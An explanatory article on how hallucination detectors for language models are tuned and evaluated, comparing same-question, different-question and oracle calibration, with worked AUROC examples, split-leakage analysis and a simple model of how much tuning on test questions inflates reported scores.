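# Choosing calibration questions for hallucination detectors: same questions, different questions and oracle tuning

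## What a hallucination detector outputs and what has to be tuned

Large language models (LLMs), which generate text one word-piece at a time, often produce fluent statements with no basis in fact, known as hallucinations. A reader who does not already know the right answer usually cannot spot them from the wording. A hallucination detector is a program that estimates whether an LLM's answer is false. It gives each answer a numerical detector score, and a higher score means the answer is more likely to be a hallucination. To turn scores into decisions, someone has to pick a threshold, and the detector then flags every answer that scores above it.

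Most detectors have other settings too, and researchers usually choose them by testing the detector on answers already graded right or wrong. Those answers may be to the same questions on which the researchers later report their results. How much this overlap matters depends on the kind of detector, the performance measure and how many settings they choose using these graded answers.

### Where the labels come from

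A labelled example starts with a question and a reference answer, both from a public dataset such as TriviaQA or SQuAD (questions about Wikipedia passages). The LLM answers the question. A person or a second LLM then compares the answer with the reference and marks it correct or hallucinated.

*OpenHalDet* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark that runs 16 detectors on 17 datasets, uses GPT-4o-mini as the judge. The judge's prompt contains the question, a list of acceptable answers and, where the dataset has one, a list of known wrong answers. One demonstration in the prompt asks who wrote Hamlet. "William Shakespeare" and "Shakespeare" are both acceptable, so the answer "It was written by Shakespeare" counts as correct. Another asks for the richest person who did not finish high school. Bill Gates is on the list of known wrong answers, so an answer naming him counts as a hallucination.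 If the LLM replies that it does not know, the judge records an abstention, and the benchmark leaves that reply out of the scoring.

The labels contain some noise, because two reasonable graders disagree on roughly one answer in thirteen. *Verify when Uncertain* (Xue, Greenewald and colleagues, 2025) uses GPT-4 as judge and cites a check of it from *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024), in which two human raters agreed with each other on 92% of answers and with GPT-4 on 93% on average. The labels also cover more kinds of error than some detectors target. Farquhar and colleagues built their detector for what they call confabulations, errors that change arbitrarily from one run to the next, but they score it on all wrong answers, including mistakes that the LLM picked up from its training data and repeats every time.

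### Disagreement between samples, and classifiers on internal states

One family of detectors asks the LLM the same question several times and measures how far the answers disagree. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of a medical question about the target of the drug sotorasib, to which an LLM sometimes answers KRAS G12C (correct) and sometimes KRAS G12D (wrong), with identical instructions. Their score, semantic entropy, takes three steps. They sample ten answers at a high temperature (the setting that controls randomness), group the answers that mean the same thing, and compute the entropy of the groups. Two answers belong together if each entails the other, which a language model decides. In the simplest version, with $p_c$ as the share of sampled answers in group $c$,

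$$SE = -\sum_c p_c \ln p_c .$$

Ten answers with one meaning give an entropy of 0, a split of six against four gives 0.67, and ten different meanings give 2.30. Mean pairwise distance compares the answers without grouping them. An entailment model grades every pair between 0 and 1, and the distance is one minus the average grade. If the six-four split gets grades of exactly 1 within each group and 0 across groups, 52 of the 100 ordered pairs get a 1 (counting each answer paired with itself), so the distance is 0.48. The sampled answers are used only to compute the score. In both papers, the label applies to a separate answer, drawn at a temperature of 0.1. An LLM that repeats the same wrong answer ten times gets a score of zero, which is the main weakness of the approach.

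The other family of detectors uses the LLM's hidden states, the long lists of numbers that its layers produce as it processes text. In *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying* (2023), Azaria and Mitchell trained a classifier on these numbers to output the probability that a statement is true. The classifier is a small neural network with hidden layers of 256, 128 and 64 units. According to *Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?* (2025), they trained five copies, one each on layers 16, 20, 24, 28 and 32 of 32-layer LLMs, to find out which layer best captured factuality. Farquhar and colleagues use a simpler classifier as a baseline, a logistic regression on the final hidden state. Once trained, such classifiers need no repeated sampling, but they need labelled answers to train on. In *Semantic Entropy Probes* (2024), Kossen, Han and colleagues proposed a hybrid that trains a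 classifier on hidden states to predict semantic entropy instead of correctness, so training needs no truth labels and the finished detector needs no extra samples.

### AUROC, accuracy and AURAC

Papers mostly compare detectors by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The curve plots the share of hallucinated answers a detector flags against the share of correct answers it flags, across all thresholds. The area equals the probability that a randomly chosen hallucinated answer scores higher than a randomly chosen correct one (Farquhar et al.). A perfect detector has an AUROC of 1, and random guessing gives 0.5.

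For example, suppose a detector scores three hallucinated answers 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and three correct answers 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. There are nine pairs of one hallucinated and one correct answer. The hallucinated answers at 0.9 and 0.7 outscore all three correct ones, which gives six pairs in the right order. The one at 0.4 outscores the correct answers at 0.3 and 0.1 but not the one at 0.6, which gives two more. Eight of the nine pairs are in the right order, so the AUROC is 8/9, or about 0.89.

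Accuracy on the same six answers depends on where the threshold sits:

| Threshold | Hallucinated answers flagged | Correct answers flagged | Right verdicts out of 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 3 | 2 | 4 |
| 0.35 | 3 | 1 | 5 |
| 0.50 | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| 0.65 | 2 | 0 | 5 |
| 0.80 | 1 | 0 | 4 |

No threshold classifies all six answers correctly, because the hallucinated answer at 0.4 scores lower than the correct one at 0.6. Two quite different thresholds get five right, which is the best possible result, one with a false alarm and the other with a missed hallucination. The labels alone are not enough to determine which threshold a hospital or a search engine should prefer.

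AURAC, the area under the rejection-accuracy curve, measures how accurate an LLM becomes if it refuses the questions whose answers score highest. The curve plots the accuracy on the X% of answers with the lowest scores against X. Farquhar and colleagues note that AURAC depends more than AUROC does on how accurate the LLM was without refusals.

Farquhar and colleagues report an average AUROC of 0.790 for semantic entropy over 30 combinations of task and LLM, against 0.687 for their logistic regression on hidden states. Newer results conflict on which kind of detector is better. *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs* (2026) reports 0.884 for semantic entropy on TriviaQA with Llama 3.2 3B, a small open LLM, and 0.813 for the better of two hidden-state classifiers. Li and colleagues use the instruction-tuned version of that LLM, average over several question-answering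 datasets, and get 0.66 for semantic entropy and 0.76 for the Azaria-Mitchell classifier. These two results can both be right, because the questions and implementation details differ. Papers cite gaps of this size, about 0.07 to 0.10, when they claim that one detector beats another, so a tuning procedure that adds a few hundredths to a reported AUROC matters.

### What the labels may set

At a minimum, labels can be used to set the threshold. *Principled Detection of Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Multiple Testing* (2025) describes the existing sampling-based methods as comparing a measured quantity with an empirical threshold, meaning one chosen from data. In *Uncertainty Quantification for Language Models*, Bouchard and Chauhan (2025) search a grid of thresholds for the one with the best F1, a measure that combines the share of flags that are right with the share of targets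 that are flagged. (Their scores are higher for more confident answers, so they flag answers below the threshold.) Even a fine grid offers few distinct choices, because a single threshold can divide six answers with six different scores into flagged and unflagged in only seven ways. Even the two-threshold detector that Xue and colleagues test has only two numbers to set.

Next come the hyperparameters, a handful of choices that shape the score itself. Which layer of the LLM should the classifier read? If a detector averages two scores, how much weight should each get? Xue and colleagues face that choice when they mix the disagreement among an LLM's own answers with its disagreement with a second LLM:

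$$(1-\lambda)\,\mathrm{MPD}_{\text{self}} + \lambda\,\mathrm{MPD}_{\text{cross}},$$

where MPD is the mean pairwise distance and $\lambda$ is the weight on the second LLM. Kernel language entropy, a relative of semantic entropy, replaces hard groups of answers with a kernel, a function that grades how similar two answers are, and someone has to set how quickly that similarity fades (the kernel's width). Xue and colleagues point out that its developers used labelled data to tune such choices.

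HaloScope, one of the detectors in *OpenHalDet*, is known for using unlabelled answers, but the version that Li and colleagues run uses labels to choose its settings. It projects hidden states onto up to 15 directions and can treat either high or low scores as signs of hallucination, which gives up to 30 variants. It keeps the variant with the best AUROC on the training labels, then tries 17 cut-off points and chooses among them by AUROC on the labels too.

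Fitted parameters are far more numerous. In a 7-billion-parameter LLM such as Llama 2 7B, a hidden state has 4,096 numbers, so a logistic regression on it has 4,097 coefficients. Farquhar and colleagues train theirs on 400 labelled examples per dataset, or about ten coefficients per label. With hidden states of this size, the first layer of the Azaria-Mitchell network alone has more than a million weights. A training algorithm adjusts all the parameters together until the classifier's output matches the labels as closely as it can. With so many parameters, the classifier can also fit chance features of the training answers.

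A detector's name does not show how heavily it depends on labels, so one has to read the implementation. Kossen and colleagues trained their classifier on semantic entropy, but Li and colleagues fit their version of it directly to the correct and hallucinated labels. Li and colleagues also fit MIND, a hidden-state classifier, to these labels, although its developers trained it without them. CCS learns a direction in hidden-state space from contrasting pairs and uses labels only to determine which end of the direction stands for "hallucinated".

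### What AUROC leaves to tune

AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so it needs no threshold. Doubling every score in the six-answer example, or taking its square root, leaves the AUROC at 0.89. But a different layer, weight or kernel width can change the order, so tuning can still affect the results of a paper that reports only AUROC.

For example, suppose that a second detector scores the same six answers. It gives 0.8 to the hallucinated answer that the first detector scored 0.4, gives 0.2 to the correct answer that the first scored 0.6, and agrees with the first on the other four. If the second detector has weight $\lambda$ and the first has weight $1 - \lambda$, the hallucinated answer scores $0.4 + 0.4\lambda$ and the correct one $0.6 - 0.4\lambda$. Below $\lambda = 0.25$, the pair stays in the wrong order and the AUROC stays at 0.89. Above it, all nine pairs are in the right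 order and the AUROC is 1. A researcher who tried a few weights on these six labels and kept the best would report a perfect AUROC without setting a threshold.

Bouchard and Chauhan use graded answers to choose the weights of an ensemble, which is a weighted average of several scores, in two procedures. The first chooses the weights to maximise AUROC and then chooses a threshold separately. The second chooses the weights and threshold together to maximise F1. For the reported figures, they split the data into five parts, tune on four and evaluate on the fifth, and average the results over the five rotations.

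### Two meanings of calibration

A configuration is a complete set of values for a detector's settings, such as its threshold, layer, weights and kernel parameters. Calibration here means using labelled answers to choose a configuration. These answers form the calibration set, which many papers call the validation set. Researchers then score the chosen configuration on the test set, which also consists of labelled answers.

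"Calibrated" has another meaning in this literature. Forecasters call a stated probability calibrated if it matches the frequency of the event, so that about 80% of the answers with a stated 80% chance of being wrong are wrong. Li and colleagues use the word both ways, once for fitting an extra component to data and once for the match between an LLM's stated confidence and the facts. A detector can separate hallucinations from correct answers well without being calibrated in the forecasters' sense, and vice versa. If the six scores above are divided by ten, the detector keeps its AUROC of 0.89 and can still get five of the six verdicts right with a threshold of 0.065 instead of 0.65. But as probabilities, the new scores average 5% on a set in which half the answers are hallucinated. If a detector instead gives all six answers a score of 0.5, its probabilities match the frequency exactly,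 but its AUROC is 0.5, no better than chance.

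## Same-question, different-question and oracle tuning defined

The meaning of a detector's reported score depends on what the calibration set and the test set share. They can share the answers, only the questions, only the dataset, or only the task of answering questions. For example, suppose the test set contains the question "What is the capital of Australia?" and the LLM has answered "Sydney" (the capital is Canberra).

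| Design | What the two sets share | What the calibration set holds on Australia's capital |
|---|---|---|
| Reuse of the test answers | Questions and answers | The test answer "Sydney", with its label |
| Same-question calibration | Questions | A newly sampled answer, with its own label |
| Different-question calibration | Dataset | Nothing, only other trivia questions |
| Cross-dataset calibration | Task | Nothing, only questions from another dataset, such as SQuAD |

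Suppose the detector uses semantic entropy, and the ten samples for the test question split into seven for Sydney and three for Canberra. The entropy is 0.61, so the detector flags the answer only if the threshold is below 0.61. A researcher who reuses the test answers can see this and has a reason to choose 0.60.

In same-question calibration, the LLM answers the question again. It says "Sydney" again, but the new samples split eight to two, with an entropy of 0.50. Calibrating on this hallucination lowers the threshold below 0.50, and any threshold that catches it also catches the test answer. (The LLM could also have said "Canberra" this time, so the label can change even though the correct answer doesn't.) In different-question calibration, the threshold depends on answers about other things, such as Canada's capital or Queen Victoria's husband, and the detector may miss "Sydney". In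 cross-dataset calibration, even the typical level of the scores may differ. If the LLM's answers to SQuAD questions vary more in general, the best threshold there might be 0.90, too high to catch "Sydney".

In same-question calibration, every test question has a counterpart in the calibration set. One label among hundreds barely moves a threshold, but the combined effect of these labels can favour the test set. Xue and colleagues compare same-question with different-question calibration, using 400 calibration answers and 400 test answers in both cases. They call different-question calibration a practical setting and same-question calibration an oracle setting, because the oracle thresholds rely on the truth about the test questions.

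Oracle tuning is the wider term for choosing a configuration using the truth about the test questions, which a user would not have. For example, a researcher who tries ten layers, checks the test AUROC of each and reports the best one has tuned on the test answers, even if the paper describes a separate calibration set.

### Question-level and answer-level splits

Researchers who train a classifier usually divide one pool of labelled answers into a training part and a test part. Sharma, Sayem and Ibrahim (2026), in *LLM Hallucination Detection via Low-rank Multilinear Decomposition*, sampled ten answers to each question and compared two ways of dividing them. A question-level split assigns whole questions at random, keeping all ten answers to a question together. An answer-level split assigns each answer at random, regardless of its question.

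With an answer-level split, most questions end up on both sides. If each answer has a 75% chance of going into training, the share of questions with answers on both sides is

$$1 - 0.75^{10} - 0.25^{10} \approx 0.944 .$$

Sharma and colleagues found that between 92.6% and 95.7% of the questions in their data had answers in both the training and test sets. The overlap is even greater for a single test answer. The chance that all nine other answers to its question also landed in the test set is $0.25^9$, or about 1 in 262,000. On average, between six and seven of them are in the training set, with their labels. So an answer-level split with ten answers per question is in effect same-question calibration. With two answers per question, only 37.5% of questions would have answers in both sets.

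The two splits produce training and test sets of nearly the same size, so a reader cannot tell from the reported counts which split a paper used. Sharma and colleagues had to read the released code of HARP, a rival detector, to find that it splits by answer.

They also write that the choice of split affects detectors that score individual answers but not those that give each question a single score. This is true of semantic entropy as they run it, with nothing fitted to labels, but it would not be true of a kernel method if a researcher chose its width on the labelled half of an answer-level split, because those labels would reveal information about the test questions.

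Splitting the data by question does not guarantee that the training and test questions are similar. Sharma and colleagues train only on questions that the LLM answered correctly at least once in ten attempts, but their test set also includes all the questions it never answered correctly. The test questions are therefore new and harder on average.

### New responses at old inputs

Regression theory has an exact counterpart to the difference between same-question and different-question calibration. *From Fixed-X to Random-X Regression* (Rosset and Tibshirani, 2017) starts with $n$ pairs of an input $x_i$ and a response $y_i = f(x_i) + \epsilon_i$, where $\epsilon_i$ is noise. A learning procedure turns these pairs into a prediction rule $\hat f_n$. The paper defines three settings, which differ in the inputs at which the rule makes predictions.

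In the Fixed-X setting, the inputs are constants, such as drug doses that an experimenter chose in advance. The rule has to predict new responses $\tilde y_i$ at exactly those inputs, and its error is

$$\mathrm{ErrF} = \mathbb{E}_{Y,\tilde Y}\Big[\tfrac1n\sum_{i=1}^n \big(\tilde y_i - \hat f_n(x_i)\big)^2\Big].$$

In the Same-X setting, the inputs are a random sample, but the rule still predicts new responses at the inputs in that sample. The formula is the same except that the average also runs over the samples of inputs that one could have drawn:

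$$\mathrm{ErrS} = \mathbb{E}_{X,Y,\tilde Y}\Big[\tfrac1n\sum_{i=1}^n \big(\tilde y_i - \hat f_n(x_i)\big)^2\Big].$$

In the Random-X setting, the rule has to predict the response $y_0$ at a new input $x_0$ from the same population:

$$\mathrm{ErrR} = \mathbb{E}_{X,Y,x_0,y_0}\big(y_0 - \hat f_n(x_0)\big)^2 .$$

For detectors, let $x$ be the question and let the noise include everything that changes when the LLM answers it again. Same-question calibration followed by a test on fresh answers measures the Same-X error, or the Fixed-X error if one cares only about this list of questions. Different-question calibration measures the Random-X error. Reusing the test answers for calibration gives the training error, which compares $\hat f_n(x_i)$ with the same $y_i$ used to fit it. Cross-dataset calibration has no counterpart in this framework, because $x_0$ always comes from the same population as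 the other inputs.

An extreme example shows how far apart the Same-X and Random-X errors can be. Suppose an LLM always gets the same half of the questions right and the other half wrong, and the "detector" is a lookup table of the calibration questions with their labels (1 for a hallucination, 0 for a correct answer). The table is always right on fresh answers to those questions, so its Same-X error is 0. It has no entry for a new question, so it outputs 0.5 and its Random-X error is 0.25, the same as for a detector that outputs 0.5 for every question.

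Rosset and Tibshirani use "optimism" for the gap between any of these errors and the training error. For a detector tuned on the test questions and scored on fresh answers, the relevant gap is ErrR minus ErrS. They prove that this gap is never negative for ordinary least squares. But it can be negative for ridge regression, which shrinks the coefficients towards zero, if the shrinkage is heavy, so new questions can give a lower error than old ones.

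### Three meanings of "oracle"

Xue and colleagues use "oracle" for two things in one paper. One is the oracle setting, where the thresholds rely on the truth about the test questions. The other is a "supervised oracle", a graph network they train on labels to estimate the best result the agreement among sampled answers allows. This supervised ceiling need not involve any knowledge of the test questions, and they draw its training and test samples independently.

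Software testers use "oracle" in a third sense. *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, by Barr, Harman and colleagues, defines a test oracle as a procedure that separates correct from incorrect behaviour in the program under test, and traces the term to a 1978 paper by William Howden. *LLM-Based Test Oracles* (2026) gives the example of a function that determines whether a year is a leap year. If a tester enters 1900 and the function returns "false", the tester can check the result only with a source for the rule that years divisible by 100 are leap years only if they are also divisible by 400. The difficulty of finding such a source is called the test oracle problem. According to *A Review on Oracle Issues in Machine Learning* (2021), finding one for machine-learning systems remains hard because many of the desired properties are difficult to specify formally.

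Barr and colleagues also define a "ground truth" oracle, which always gives the right answer but is available only in trivial cases. They call a real test oracle sound if everything it accepts is correct according to the ground truth, and complete if it accepts everything that is correct. An LLM judge that grades answers against a reference list is a test oracle. It is unsound if it passes a wrong answer and incomplete if it rejects a correct answer that is worded unusually.

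The study by Xue and colleagues involves all three senses of "oracle". GPT-4 is the test oracle that labels the answers, the same-question thresholds are oracle tuning, and the graph network is the supervised ceiling. The senses interact because oracle tuning treats GPT-4's verdicts as the truth. If GPT-4 wrongly accepts "Sydney", it will probably do so in both the calibration and test sets. Same-question calibration then adapts the detector to GPT-4's mistake, which raises the detector's test score.

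Two earlier debates in machine learning also concerned choices made with data that a user would not have. The first was about domain generalisation, which means training a classifier on some kinds of data, such as photographs and cartoons, so that it works on another kind, such as sketches. In *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020) separated methods that choose settings on the training domains from one that uses labelled data from the test domain, which they called an oracle. They argued that an algorithm without a stated selection rule is incomplete. In *True Few-Shot Learning with Language Models*, Perez, Kiela and Cho (2021) objected that researchers who claimed to teach LLMs a task from a few examples had often used many more labelled examples to choose the prompt. When they allowed only the few examples, the two selection rules they tested did only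 slightly better on average than picking a prompt at random.

### Known people or new people

In 2017, medical researchers argued about the same choice for data grouped by patient instead of by question. *The need to approximate the use-case in clinical machine learning* (Saeb, Lonini and colleagues, 2017) compares two ways of dividing data from phones and wearable sensors. Record-wise validation assigns records at random, like an answer-level split. Subject-wise validation keeps each person's records together, like a question-level split.

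They illustrate the danger with four people and one feature, walking speed. Two healthy people walk at 1.0 and 0.4 metres per second, and two people with Parkinson's disease walk at 0.6 and 0.2. Speed predicts the disease poorly here, and a subject-wise test gives about 50% accuracy. But if each person contributes ten records and the split is record-wise, the training data already include records from the person who walks at 0.4, labelled healthy. The classifier can then identify each person by speed, and its accuracy is 100%.

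In real recordings of 30 people doing six activities, such as sitting or climbing stairs, the record-wise error was about 2% regardless of the number of people included. The subject-wise error was 27% with two people and fell to about 7% with 30 people and 30 folds. Each person did all six activities, so recognising the person was not enough to predict the label. The classifier must have benefited from training on other recordings of how that person moves. The same could happen with hallucination detectors when an LLM's ten answers to a question include both right and wrong ones.

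Saeb and colleagues also ran a simulation in which they could measure the true error on ten additional people. The subject-wise estimate was much closer to the true error than the record-wise estimate, although the gap between the two estimates shrank as the number of people increased from 4 to 32. They also reviewed 62 published papers, 28 of which had used record-wise validation. The median error was 5.6% in the record-wise papers that reported an accuracy and 13.0% in the subject-wise ones. This comparison is weaker evidence because the papers also differed in their diseases, sensors and classifiers.

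Max Little, a reviewer of the paper, disagreed in Little, Varoquaux and colleagues (2017), *Using and understanding cross-validation strategies. Perspectives on Saeb et al*. In his model, each record is an independent draw from a mixture of people. The records cluster by person but are otherwise independent, so a random split makes the training and test sets independent and identically distributed, as the theory of cross-validation requires. With a subject-wise split, the two sets are no longer identically distributed, because the people in training have different distributions from those in the test. The classifier may then do badly because the split has removed a necessary part of the pattern from its training data. In one set of clinical data, he found such a mismatch for every person on the feature he examined, while successive records from the same person were almost uncorrelated.

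Little accepted that classifiers can exploit identity, but he thought researchers should remove the confound instead of changing the validation method. If all the healthy people in a study are younger than the patients, a classifier can detect age, and a subject-wise split will not reveal the problem. He also warned that estimates based on a few very different people vary a lot. He suggested running both kinds of validation and treating an unexpected gap between their results as a sign of confounding.

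Saeb and colleagues replied that a diagnostic tool has to work on new patients. They wrote that with a small group of people and a record-wise split, one could diagnose Parkinson's disease from the length of their noses. They conceded that even subject-wise validation can overestimate performance, because the developers have usually seen the test subjects' data and may adjust the settings to suit it.

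Much of the disagreement comes from different assumptions about future data. In Little's model, the next record comes from the same mixture, so it can belong to a person already in the data, and a random split imitates that well. Saeb and colleagues assume a clinic where the next patient is someone not in the data, which makes the mismatch that Little objects to part of the task. Gaël Varoquaux, the other reviewer, formalized this by writing the outcome as a function of the measurements $X$ and the person's identity $Z$. For a claim about new people, the expected error has to average over $Z$, so all of a person's records belong on one side of the split. The error is instead conditional on $Z$ when forecasting for a person whose history is known, and that person should appear on both sides.

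Saeb and colleagues make the stronger argument for most detector studies, because people use detectors on questions whose answers they do not know. But Little's warning about other confounds still applies. If an LLM gets most chemistry questions wrong, a classifier can improve its score by learning to recognise chemistry questions, even with a question-level split.

Some later researchers report both record-wise and subject-wise results. *Whole blood gene expression within days after total-body irradiation*, a study of 24 minipigs with three samples each, calls this current best practice, on the grounds that record-wise validation overestimates performance and subject-wise validation underestimates it. Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer (2026), in *Model validation in machine learning*, instead argue that the unit kept together in a split must match whatever will be new when the model is used. In their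 example, 600 brain recordings from 30 people count as 30 independent units for a claim about new people. By the same reasoning, the 8,170 answers that Sharma and colleagues sampled for TruthfulQA's 817 questions count as 817 units for a claim about new questions. Baygin and colleagues add that repeating a split many times makes the result more stable but cannot correct a split on the wrong unit.

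### Repeated questions, paraphrases and a second LLM

Suppose a help desk gets the same 500 questions every day and an LLM writes new replies each time. The staff grade Monday's replies, choose a threshold and use it from Tuesday on. Same-question calibration is the right design here, and it is not oracle tuning, because the staff know the correct answers to the questions they will face. Different-question calibration would estimate performance on questions the help desk doesn't get.

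The case is less common than it sounds. Staff who know the right answers to all 500 questions could compare each new reply with the stored answer, which would probably work better than a detector without access to it. Real help desks also get some new questions. If these make up one question in ten, and the detector is 92% accurate on familiar questions and 80% on new ones, its overall accuracy is 90.8%, which neither design measures alone. The test replies should also come from later days than the calibration replies. Saeb and colleagues point out that randomly splitting one person's records lets a classifier use information from the future. The same would happen if the refund policy changed between Monday and Friday and the staff mixed replies from both days.

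Paraphrases are harder to classify. "Which city is the Australian capital?" and "What is the capital of Australia?" may have different identifiers in a dataset, so a program that splits by identifier can put one in each set. But anyone who knows the truth about one knows the truth about the other, so for oracle tuning they are the same question. Sharma and colleagues merged duplicate questions in TriviaQA before splitting it, but merging exact duplicates does not catch rewordings. The boundary between same and different questions is also not sharp. "In which city does the Australian parliament meet?" is about a different fact, but an LLM that gives Sydney as the capital will probably get both wrong.

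A researcher can also put the same questions to two LLMs, calibrate the detector on the first LLM's answers and test it on the second's. The second LLM's answers and hidden states are new to the detector, but the correct answers are the same, and both LLMs may well find the same questions difficult. Labels can carry over well between LLMs. Sharma and colleagues trained a detector on labelled answers from Qwen2.5-7B and applied it to LLaMA-3.1-8B, after fitting a linear map between the two LLMs' internal representations on unlabelled answers. On TruthfulQA, the detector had an AUROC of 0.874, compared with 0.892 for one trained on LLaMA's own labels. Without the map, its AUROC was 0.637. They used a question-level split for this experiment. If the same questions had been used for training and testing, a high score could have come partly from recognising questions that Qwen had got wrong.

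## Why tuning on the test questions raises the reported score

Suppose two configurations of a detector are equally good. Configuration A gives the right verdict on 90% of geography answers and 80% of history answers, and for configuration B these percentages are reversed. If users ask about both topics equally often, each configuration is right 85% of the time. A researcher draws 400 questions at random and happens to get 220 on geography and 180 on history. (A draw at least this lopsided comes up about once in twenty.) On these questions, the expected accuracy is 85.5% for A and 84.5% for B, so the researcher will probably choose A. If the LLM answers the same 400 questions again, A's expected accuracy is still 85.5%, because 220 of the questions are still about geography. On another 400 questions drawn at random, A's expected accuracy is 85%.

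Nobody cheated here, and the detector didn't recognise any question. The general argument has four premises:

1. Any finite set of questions favours some configurations over others by luck.
2. Tuning picks configurations that do well on the calibration set, and these tend to be lucky as well as good.
3. New answers to the same questions keep much of that luck.
4. Other questions, drawn independently from the same population, keep none of it.

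If all four premises hold, same-question calibration gives a test score that is too high on average, and different-question calibration does not. The first and fourth premises follow from random sampling. The second and third need evidence, and the third is more doubtful.

### Evidence that tuning picks up luck

Cawley and Talbot (2010), in *On Over-fitting in Model Selection and Subsequent Selection Bias in Performance Evaluation*, tested the second premise on artificial data, where they could compute a classifier's true error. They drew 1,000 samples of 64 points each. For every sample, they adjusted the classifier's settings step by step to reduce its cross-validation error, which is the error on parts of the sample held out from training. The average cross-validation error kept falling. The average true error also fell at first, but after 30 to 40 steps it slowly began to rise, because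 further tuning only fitted quirks of each sample.

They also measured the effect on 13 standard datasets, with a classifier that had only two settings to tune. First, they tuned once on all the data and then estimated the error by ten-fold cross-validation with those settings fixed. Then they compared this with retuning the settings in each fold, using only the data outside the held-out part. Tuning on all the data gave the lower error on all 13 datasets, and on 11 of them the difference was more than twice its standard error. The median difference was only 0.2 percentage points, but the largest was 1.2, on a breast cancer dataset.

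Differences of a few tenths of a point can still change a ranking. Cawley and Talbot compared three classifiers, which performed about equally well when tuned separately for each random partition of the data. They then evaluated one classifier with a popular shortcut, which tunes on the first five partitions and uses the median settings for every partition. That classifier now looked significantly better than the other two.

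Medical researchers have the same problem with a diagnostic test's cut-off value, which corresponds to a detector's threshold. Leeflang, Moons and colleagues (2008) warn in *Bias in sensitivity and specificity caused by data-driven selection of optimal cutoff values* that choosing the cut-off from the study data can make the test look more accurate than it is, both in the share of patients it detects and the share of healthy people it clears.

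### The size of the inflation

A simple model shows what the inflation depends on. Suppose a researcher compares $K$ configurations with the same true performance $\mu$. The estimates for configuration $k$ on the calibration set and the test set are

$$C_k = \mu + q_k + a_k, \qquad T_k = \mu + q_k + a'_k ,$$

where $q_k$ is the luck that comes from the questions, and $a_k$ and $a'_k$ are the luck that comes from each set of answers. All three are normally distributed with mean zero, and they are independent of each other and between configurations. Each estimate has standard error $s$. The questions account for a share $r$ of the error variance, so $q_k$ has variance $rs^2$ and the other two have variance $(1-r)s^2$. The errors of one configuration in the two sets then correlate at $r$.

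The researcher picks the configuration with the highest $C_k$. Its expected calibration score is $\mu + s\,m_K$, where $m_K$ is the expected maximum of $K$ independent standard normal variables. Because the errors are normal and correlate at $r$, a configuration that scored above its true performance by some amount in calibration will, on average, exceed it by $r$ times that amount in the test. So the expected inflation of the winner's test score is

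$$\mathbb{E}[T_{\text{winner}}] - \mu = r\, s\, m_K .$$

If the researcher tunes on different questions, the test set has its own question luck, so the correlation is 0 and the inflation disappears. If the researcher reuses the test answers, $a'_k$ equals $a_k$ and the correlation is 1. New answers to the same questions give a correlation between 0 and 1.

For AUROC, Hanley and McNeil (1982), in *The Meaning and Use of the Area under a Receiver Operating Characteristic*, give a formula for $s$. With a true AUROC of $A$, $n_H$ hallucinated answers and $n_C$ correct ones,

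$$s^2 = \frac{A(1-A) + (n_H-1)(Q_1-A^2) + (n_C-1)(Q_2-A^2)}{n_H\, n_C}.$$

$Q_1$ is the probability that two random hallucinated answers both outscore one random correct answer, and $Q_2$ is the probability that one random hallucinated answer outscores two random correct ones. If the scores follow exponential distributions, $Q_1 = A/(2-A)$ and $Q_2 = 2A^2/(1+A)$. Hanley and McNeil found that other plausible distributions change the standard error very little.

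For an AUROC of 0.80 and 200 answers of each kind, $Q_1$ is 0.667, $Q_2$ is 0.711 and $s$ is about 0.022. The expected maximum for 20 configurations is 1.87, so reusing the test answers adds 0.041 to the reported AUROC. The table gives the inflation for other values.

| Configurations | Expected maximum | $r = 1$ | $r = 0.8$ | $r = 1/3$ | $r = 0$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.012 | 0.010 | 0.004 | 0 |
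| 5 | 1.16 | 0.026 | 0.021 | 0.009 | 0 |
| 20 | 1.87 | 0.041 | 0.033 | 0.014 | 0 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 0.056 | 0.044 | 0.019 | 0 |

An inflation of 0.041 is about half the size of the gaps that papers cite when they claim that one detector beats another. It grows slowly with the number of configurations, increasing by only a third when the number goes from 20 to 100. It is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of answers, so using 800 answers of each kind instead of 200 would halve every figure in the table.

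Two of the model's assumptions affect the estimated inflation in opposite directions. One is that all configurations are equally good, which makes the estimate too high. Real configurations rarely are, and if one is clearly better, luck has less influence on the choice. With $r = 1$, the inflation is 0.012 for two equally good configurations and 0.0035 if one has a true AUROC 0.05 higher than the other.

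But the formula for $s$ assumes independent answers, and several answers to the same question are not independent. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) shows how much such grouping can matter for accuracy. On DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, treating the questions as independent gives a standard error of 0.44 points, while allowing for the grouping gives 1.34. Similarly, a score from 400 answers to 40 questions can vary much more by chance than one from 400 answers to 400 questions, and the inflation from tuning would rise in proportion.

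### How much luck survives new answers

Freshly sampled answers to the same questions don't guarantee a fair test. They are independent of the tuning answers once the questions are given, but both sets depend on the same draw of questions. Repeating the experiment on those questions can't reveal whether the draw was lucky.

Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, separates two sources of variation in comparisons of LLMs. Prediction noise is the variation between answers to a fixed question, and data noise is the variation from drawing the questions. Reruns on the same questions show only prediction noise. Suppose two LLMs answer 100 true-or-false questions, and A gets 50 right while B gets 52. If neither ever changes its answers, B wins by two questions in every rerun. But each LLM's number of right answers has a standard deviation of 5 across draws of 100 questions, so another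 100 questions could easily reverse the order.

The value of $r$ depends on how the total noise divides between the two. Miller writes the score on a question as its expected value $x$ plus noise with variance $\sigma^2$, so the variance of the average over $n$ questions is

$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}(x) + \mathbb{E}[\sigma^2]}{n}.$$

In his example, every answer is right or wrong, and the questions' chances of a right answer are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The question part is then 1/12 and the answer part 1/6, which makes $r$ equal to 1/3. Averaging over $m$ answers per question divides only the answer part by $m$, so

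$$r = \frac{1}{1 + 2/m}.$$

This gives 0.5 with two answers per question, 0.8 with eight and 0.83 with ten. Sampling more answers per question makes the score more precise, but a larger share of the remaining error comes from the questions. The formula also applies to a detector's accuracy if its chance of a right verdict varies in the same way across questions. It is only a rough guide for AUROC, which compares answers to different questions.

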